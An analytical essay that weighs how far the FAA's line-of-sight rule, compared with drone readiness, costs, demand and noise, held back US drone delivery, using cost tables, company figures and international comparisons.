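People blame the line-of-sight rule for the slow spread of drone delivery mainly because of labour costs. A company whose staff each supervise 32 drones spends far less on labour than one that needs a pilot and an observer for every drone. In 2013 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, predicted that drones would deliver packages within four to five years. By November 2026 Amazon's drones were making nearly 6,000 deliveries a day. That is about one in 3,300 of the packages Amazon delivers in the United States, which ShipMatrix estimates at nearly 20 million a day (cited in Herrera, 2026, *Amazon isn’t giving up on Jeff Bezos’ drone deliveries dream*).

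An opinion piece by John Stossel, Reason's *Government regulations are keeping drone delivery grounded* (2026), puts the blame on the government. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Keeping a person in sight of each drone made wide delivery areas impossible or too expensive.
2. The drones were otherwise ready.
3. Enough customers would have paid for the service.
4. So the line-of-sight rule was the main thing holding delivery back.

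Supporters add that delivery grew wherever regulators relaxed the rule.

Stossel objects that flying out of sight requires airline-level certification, which takes a long time to get. Dropping the line-of-sight rule alone would not have removed that requirement for long-range couriers.

### What it costs to keep someone watching

The labour cost of a delivery depends on wages and on how many deliveries each drone makes:

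labour cost per delivery = wages per drone-hour ÷ deliveries per drone-hour

Suppose a pilot earns $40 an hour, an observer earns $25, and each drone makes three deliveries an hour. These figures are illustrative because delivery companies rarely publish their wages or staffing costs.

| Staffing | Wages per drone-hour | Labour cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot per drone | $40 | $13.33 |
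| One pilot and one observer per drone | $65 | $21.67 |
| One pilot and eight observers along a 10-kilometre route | $240 | $80.00 |
| One pilot for 20 drones, no observers | $2 | $0.67 |
| One pilot for 32 drones, no observers | $1.25 | $0.42 |

Moving from one pilot and one observer per drone to one pilot for 20 drones saves $21 per delivery. Only $8.33 of that comes from removing the observer. The rest comes from having each pilot fly several drones at once, which a separate FAA rule forbids without the agency's permission. The effects of that rule and the line-of-sight rule are hard to separate in practice, though, since nobody could follow 20 drones by eye.

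A company could avoid paying for a line of observers by delivering only within sight of its pilot, but it would have few customers. If the pilot can see the drone up to 400 metres away, the delivery area is about half a square kilometre, which holds about 1,250 people in a suburb with 2,500 people per square kilometre. If one in 100 orders something each day, a pilot working a ten-hour shift handles 12 or 13 deliveries, at a labour cost of about $32 each. One of Amazon's sites covers about 175 square miles (450 square kilometres), which would hold 1.1 million people at the same density.

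According to FreightWaves' *Expanded drone delivery taxis toward takeoff with new FAA recommendations*, even observers who follow the drone on foot or in a vehicle can go only where the terrain and roads allow, which kept trips shorter than most operators wanted.

The best published estimate of the total cost supports the illustration. McKinsey's *Drones take to the sky, potentially disrupting last-mile delivery* estimates a direct operating cost of about $13.50 per delivery when each person operates one drone and an observer watches the airspace. Labour makes up as much as 95% of that. With 20 drones per operator, the estimate falls to between $1.50 and $2. The analysis is undated but uses figures from early 2022.

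These two estimates are consistent. If labour is 92% of $13.50, it costs $12.42, and everything else costs $1.08. Dividing the labour cost by 20 gives $0.62, for a total of $1.70. But McKinsey doesn't publish the wages or the number of deliveries behind its model, and the model covers only direct operating costs.

A delivery company also has to pay for its site, loading crew and drones, no matter who watches the flights. The site's cost per delivery depends on how many deliveries it handles. Walmart (2026) reported in May that it had made a million drone deliveries, 40% of them in the first quarter of its financial year, and that it offered the service from 66 stores. That works out to about 68 deliveries per store per day in that quarter. Amazon's 6,000 daily deliveries came from at least 13 sites, an average of at most about 460 per site.

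Suppose a site and its crew cost $1,000 a day, and a $20,000 drone lasts for 10,000 deliveries:

| Cost per delivery | 68 deliveries a day | 460 deliveries a day |
|---|---|---|
| Site and loading crew | $14.71 | $2.17 |
| Drone | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| One supervisor for 20 drones | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| **Total** | **$17.38** | **$4.84** |
| Total with a pilot and an observer for each drone | $38.38 | $25.84 |

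These costs are illustrative, but they show why the line-of-sight rule mattered so much and why removing it isn't enough. A pilot and an observer for every drone make delivery expensive even at a busy site. Without those workers, a busy site can deliver for about $4.99, the price Amazon charges customers who aren't Prime members, but a quiet site still loses money on every order.

The claim that the rule made wide delivery areas too expensive is therefore well supported.

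### Whether the drones were ready

Some companies' drones were much readier than others. A Zipline representative told the business aviation association NBAA that the company had made more than 300,000 commercial deliveries on three continents by 2022. That is about 150 a day over five and a half years, nearly all of them beyond the sight of anyone at the launch site. NBAA's article also reports the view that blaming only the rules or only the technology for holding back drone delivery is too simple.

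Amazon's drones took longer. Herrera describes FAA certification as a key problem, because the agency's usual methods assumed a pilot on board. Former employees said Amazon had also hired too few people who understood the regulatory system. In 2020 the company replaced the project's founder with a former Boeing executive, and many of the original staff left, which stalled the work while it rebuilt its technical team.

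Amazon is a useful test case because the FAA let it fly drones out of sight without observers in May 2024, before they were reliable. The December 2024 crashes and the long pause over a sensor problem came later, so the line-of-sight rule can't explain them.

Readiness also depends on what the drone has to do. A winged drone that drops blood by parachute at a rural hospital doesn't need to recognise a child or a cable in a back garden. Amazon is still working on some of the harder problems. In recent regulatory filings, it said that satellite positioning gets worse at lower altitudes and asked to use a special radio frequency in some of its tests.

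Defenders of the industry can fairly reply that the rule itself slowed this work. A company that can't fly over suburbs without observers can't easily collect the thousands of flight hours it needs to find rare faults there. This argument applies less to faults that companies could have found at a test range, such as software that mistakes a false sensor reading for a landing. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that some people in the industry considered the technology basically ready and others did not.

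### Whether customers would have paid

Surveys suggest that many people like the idea of drone delivery. In a survey of more than 4,600 consumers, McKinsey (2023) found that 56% would choose it if it was faster than the alternatives and cost no more. In a six-country survey described in McKinsey's *Drone delivery*, nearly 60% said they would use it if it were available in their area.

The condition about cost matters because the first survey would be weak evidence of demand if companies had passed on $20 or more per delivery in labour costs. People also often say they would use something and then don't, so actual orders are better evidence.

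The order figures are encouraging for the companies. The most active 25% of Wing's customers order three times a week, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Walmart to Expand Drone Delivery to 150 More Stores in 2026* (2026), and deliveries around Dallas and Atlanta tripled in six months. But the weekly figure leaves out the other 75% of customers, and low prices make it hard to judge what people would pay. Amazon, for example, charges Prime members $2.99, or nothing if they spend at least $50.

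Sucharita Kodali, a retail analyst at Forrester, thinks curiosity may explain some of the early orders for Amazon's drone delivery. She calls the service "still an experiment" and says Amazon is still working out the economics (Funk, 2026, *Amazon set to expand drone delivery of lightweight packages*). She expects drones to be more useful for light, urgent goods such as prescription medicines.

Zipline is much more optimistic. It estimates that Americans already receive 5.5 billion instant deliveries a year, and that demand would reach 55 billion if the whole country ordered as people in Dallas and Fort Worth do, according to Sataua (2026), in *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars*. In a country of about 340 million people, 55 billion deliveries a year is roughly three per person per week, so the average American, including small children, would have to order as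 often as Wing's most frequent customers.

Americans would probably have used a much larger drone delivery service than they had in 2022, as long as it was cheap. There is little evidence that they would have paid the prices that flights with observers would have required.

### Countries that allowed longer flights earlier

If the line-of-sight rule was the main obstacle, delivery should have grown faster in countries that gave permission sooner. Four countries offer a rough test:

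| Country | Early permission | Reported volume | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | The government let Zipline fly blood to hospitals out of sight from October 2016 | 12,733 blood orders from March 2017 to December 2019 | Public funding, hilly roads, few low-flying aircraft, urgent goods |
| Australia | In April 2019, CASA let Wing deliver in northern Canberra, with limits on flying hours and on crossing main roads | Wing neared 100,000 deliveries worldwide in August 2021, most of them in Australia | Suburban customers and private funding, much like the United States |
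| Ireland | Manna began deliveries in 2020 with authorisation from the national regulator under EU rules | More than 200,000 flights by 2025, including some abroad | Compact towns and short trips, mostly with food and drink |
| China | In October 2019, the regulator gave the company Antwork a trial licence for urban delivery | A different company, Meituan, completed about 450,000 orders from 2021 to the end of 2024 | Dense cities, local subsidies, and fixed routes that often end at kiosks |

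Rwanda's blood deliveries show that early permission can lead to a useful service. Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022) found that drones took about 50 minutes on average, 79 minutes less than the estimated time by road. Hospitals also threw away much less expired blood. But orders in the study averaged only 12 or 13 a day, because hospitals need a limited amount of blood. The government was willing to pay for a faster service that could save lives. Americans have less reason to pay for drone delivery of goods such as coffee, since they can drive to a shop.

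Australia is a better comparison. Wing received its approval for Canberra in the same month as its single-pilot American certificate, and both were for similar drones carrying similar goods to suburban homes. Wing said that by August 2021 it had made more than 50,000 deliveries that year in the Australian city of Logan alone. Walmart made just over 6,000 drone deliveries from 36 stores in the United States in all of 2022, according to its fact sheet on the service.

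This is fairly good evidence that the terms of American permission held Wing back, although the pandemic and Wing's choice of where to invest may also have contributed. But permission was not enough to make drone delivery widespread in Australia. Wing stopped delivering in Canberra in 2023, and drone delivery remains a small service in the country.

Drone delivery also grew modestly in China, considering the size of the market. Meituan's drones delivered 450,000 orders over four years, or about 300 a day, while the company handles tens of millions of ordinary deliveries daily. Its drones fly fixed routes to kiosks, so they don't have to find a safe spot in each customer's garden, but customers have to walk to the kiosk.

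Despite early permission, drones carried no more than a tiny share of all packages in any of these countries. Once a service was permitted, its size depended on what people wanted delivered and who paid for it.

### American growth without a general rule

The best evidence about the United States comes from Walmart, which has published its totals for several years while working with several drone companies. In January 2024 Walmart (2024) reported 20,000 deliveries over two years and announced an expansion with Wing and Zipline, both of which now had FAA approval to fly without observers. Later totals come from Walmart (2025), Fortune (2025), Walmart's May 2026 announcement and Ohlemeier (2026), in *Walmart Expands Nation’s Largest Retail Drone Delivery Operation*:

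| Date of report | Total deliveries, at least | Average per day since the previous report |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 20,000 | |
| June 2025 | 150,000 | About 250 |
| October 2025 | 300,000 | About 1,300 |
| May 2026 | 1 million | About 2,900 |
| November 2026 | 2 million | About 6,000 |

Most of this growth came from each store making more deliveries. Between 2022 and early 2026, the number of stores offering the service rose from 36 to 66, while daily deliveries per store rose from less than one to about 68. We would expect this if each store could suddenly serve a much larger area with fewer staff.

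The timing fits the argument against the rule, but other things changed too. Walmart dropped DroneUp, one of its earlier delivery partners, and relied more on Wing. The drones improved, the FAA let each pilot supervise more of them, and more people heard about the service. Growth was slow for the first year and a half after the approvals, so lack of permission was not the only obstacle.

Other companies have grown too. In autumn 2025, Nagle wrote in *A rule for the future*, a statement about the FAA's Part 108 proposal, that Wing had made more than 110,000 US deliveries in the previous 90 days, or about 1,200 a day. By October 2026, Wing's service with Walmart was open to more than 3 million customers, according to *Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The two companies plan to offer it from more than 270 stores in 2027, which would put it within reach of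 40 million people.

Zipline told Fortune in August 2026 that it makes a delivery every 20 seconds worldwide, which is about 4,300 a day. In November it agreed to add 300 sites at Walmart stores.

Amazon announced in August 2026 that it would reach nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of the year, six times as many as it served at the time. That would take far fewer than 500 sites, because one site can cover several suburbs that each count as a city. Amazon then had 11 sites, so it would need about 66 in total if the new ones each covered as many places as the existing ones.

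All of this growth took place before the FAA issued a final Part 108 rule, so a large delivery service doesn't need a general rule, at least if it belongs to a company that can afford to apply for individual approvals. The line-of-sight rule may still have held back delivery, because these companies grew only after the FAA had released them from it.

The companies are still far from their targets. Amazon wants to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, according to FLYING, and Uber and Zipline together aim for a million a day by the end of 2029. Each target is roughly 230 times the current daily volume of Amazon or Zipline. DoorDash, which recently received its own FAA certification, has completed tens of thousands of drone deliveries, compared with more than 10 billion orders across its network.

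### Limits that remain without the rule

#### Weight, range and yards

Amazon says that more than 60% of its most frequently bought items are within its drones' size and five-pound weight limits. Walmart says in a fact sheet that 85% of the items in one of its smaller grocery shops are small and light enough for drones that can carry ten pounds. These figures overstate the share of orders a drone could carry, because people often buy several things at once. For example, four two-pound items would each be light enough for Amazon's drones, but together they would be too heavy.

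Josh Lowitz, a retail researcher who visited Amazon's drone laboratory, told Fortune that the drones need a clear space with a radius of ten feet. Trees, garden furniture and inflatable pools can take up that space. In August 2026 an Amazon drone dropped a package into a customer's swimming pool in Richmond, Texas. Apartment buildings are harder still, and DoorDash relies on human couriers to find their way around them.

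Lowitz also thinks Amazon could reach rural customers by increasing its range from seven miles to 15. That would make the area around each site about 4.6 times as large, but much of the added area would have few people.

#### Weather and darkness

Amazon's drones can fly in light rain, but a storm stops deliveries at every nearby site. Retail Dive reports that Amazon doesn't offer drone delivery at night. A company that promises delivery within 30 minutes therefore has to pay for drivers as well as drones, to cover evenings and bad weather.

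#### Noise and local opposition

Amazon says its drone is quieter during a delivery than an idling truck and sounds like a window fan on a low setting in flight. Residents near some sites disagree. IBTimes UK's *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'* (2026) describes complaints in Michigan about noise, privacy and the number of flights.

Both sides can be right, because the FAA's test for a significant effect uses average noise. For daytime flights, the average over 24 hours is:

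average noise = noise energy of one flight in decibels + 10 × log₁₀(number of flights) − 49.4

The last term spreads the sound over the 86,400 seconds in a day. In its nationwide review, the FAA used about 78 decibels for the loudest delivery drone in cruise. If 100 of them pass over a house each day, the average is 78 + 20 − 49.4, or about 49 decibels. That is far below the 65 decibels at which the FAA may consider an increase significant. But if those flights were spread evenly over ten hours, someone at home would hear a drone every six minutes.

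Amazon left Lockeford, California, and College Station, Texas, after residents complained about the drones' buzzing. The complaints may have contributed to the closures, but this isn't proven. More deliveries will bring more noise, so noise will become a greater constraint as companies remove others.

#### Approvals

A local pharmacy chain would probably gain more from Part 108's simpler permits than Amazon or Wing would, because it can't spread the cost of federal and local approvals over many sites as large companies can.

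### Whether caution prevented harm

Defenders of the FAA can point to the crashes that happened after it gave permission. Amazon's record in November 2026 suggested very roughly one crash per 180,000 deliveries, which would mean five or six crashes a day at a million daily deliveries, the kind of volume companies are aiming for. If the FAA had allowed flights on that scale in 2019, when drones were less reliable, companies would have exposed people on the ground to much of the testing without their consent.

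Mistakes are also easier to fix when fleets are small. Amazon was able to stop its deliveries for several months in 2025 because few customers depended on them. If an accident had killed a child during the first year of mass delivery, the public might have turned against the technology for much longer than the FAA delayed it. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that companies can't expand without public confidence in safety.

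The case against caution is that drone flights may replace car trips that are more dangerous. According to Walmart's November announcement, Zipline has flown 150 million miles without a major safety incident. On American roads, about 1.26 people die for every 100 million miles driven, so driving the same distance would lead to about 1.9 deaths on average. Drone accident reports don't include the risk from car trips that drones could safely have replaced.

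Zipline's record is impressive but doesn't yet prove that drones are safer per mile. If they were exactly as deadly as cars, there would still be about a 15% chance of no deaths in 150 million miles:

e^(−1.9) ≈ 0.15

Zipline also flew many of those miles over rural Africa, where there are fewer people below, and the announcement doesn't define a "major" incident. But a drone usually flies a shorter distance than a car would drive, which counts in its favour.

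Caution about crowded suburbs was reasonable while companies were still finding basic faults in their drones, but the line-of-sight rule was a crude way to apply it because it treated a proven aircraft over farmland much like a new one over a housing estate. Observers were also not very good at judging when a drone was about to meet another aircraft. The FAA could have allowed longer flights over thinly populated land earlier and used the results to decide when to let each company fly over suburbs. Rwanda's experience suggests that this would have worked for some services, although Rwanda had fewer low-flying aircraft than most of the United States.

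CSIS sees a related mistake in the Part 108 proposal. The FAA would partly use the number of people on the ground to decide where drones need sensors to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their positions. That number is a good guide to the damage a falling drone could do, but it poorly predicts how often a drone will meet aircraft such as crop-sprayers.

### How much of the delay was due to the rule

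The answer depends on the period and the company:

| Period | What most US delivery companies could do | What probably held delivery back most |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2018 | Demonstrations and short flights in sight | Drones that weren't ready for suburbs, with the rule slowing the work to improve them |
| 2019–2023 | Certified delivery, generally with observers | The line-of-sight rule for Wing and Zipline; both the rule and the drone for Amazon |
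| 2024–2026 | Flights without observers for a few companies | Approvals for new companies; reliability, site costs, demand and noise for established ones |

The rule therefore did limit drone delivery, and from 2019 to 2023 it was probably the most important limit for the companies with the best drones. The cost calculation, Wing's faster growth in Australia and the rise in deliveries per Walmart store all support this. The rule is much harder to blame for Amazon's 13-year delay, since the company had trouble with its staff and aircraft, and its difficulties continued after it got permission. The rule also cannot explain why drones still carry such a small share of packages in places where companies may fly out of sight.

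If the FAA had dropped the rule in 2016, Wing and Zipline might have reached their 2026 volumes several years sooner. Bezos's prediction probably would not have come true.

In Aviation Week's *Waypoint*, industry officials describe Part 108 as a starting point for growth and don't expect it to remove the remaining obstacles by itself. It could even make operating harder for companies that already have permission. Nagle warned that the draft would "significantly curtail" Wing's current flights, partly because it would require security checks for restaurant staff who load packages and, in some areas, sensors to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their positions. Wing has an interest in avoiding those costs, but its objection shows that a general rule can be stricter than the exemptions it replaces.

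The first years under Part 108 will provide a better test than any available now. If permission is still the main obstacle, small companies that could never afford an air-carrier certificate should start services and get enough orders to run their sites at capacity. If most of them get permits but make only a few dozen deliveries a day, cost and demand will have been the more important limits.
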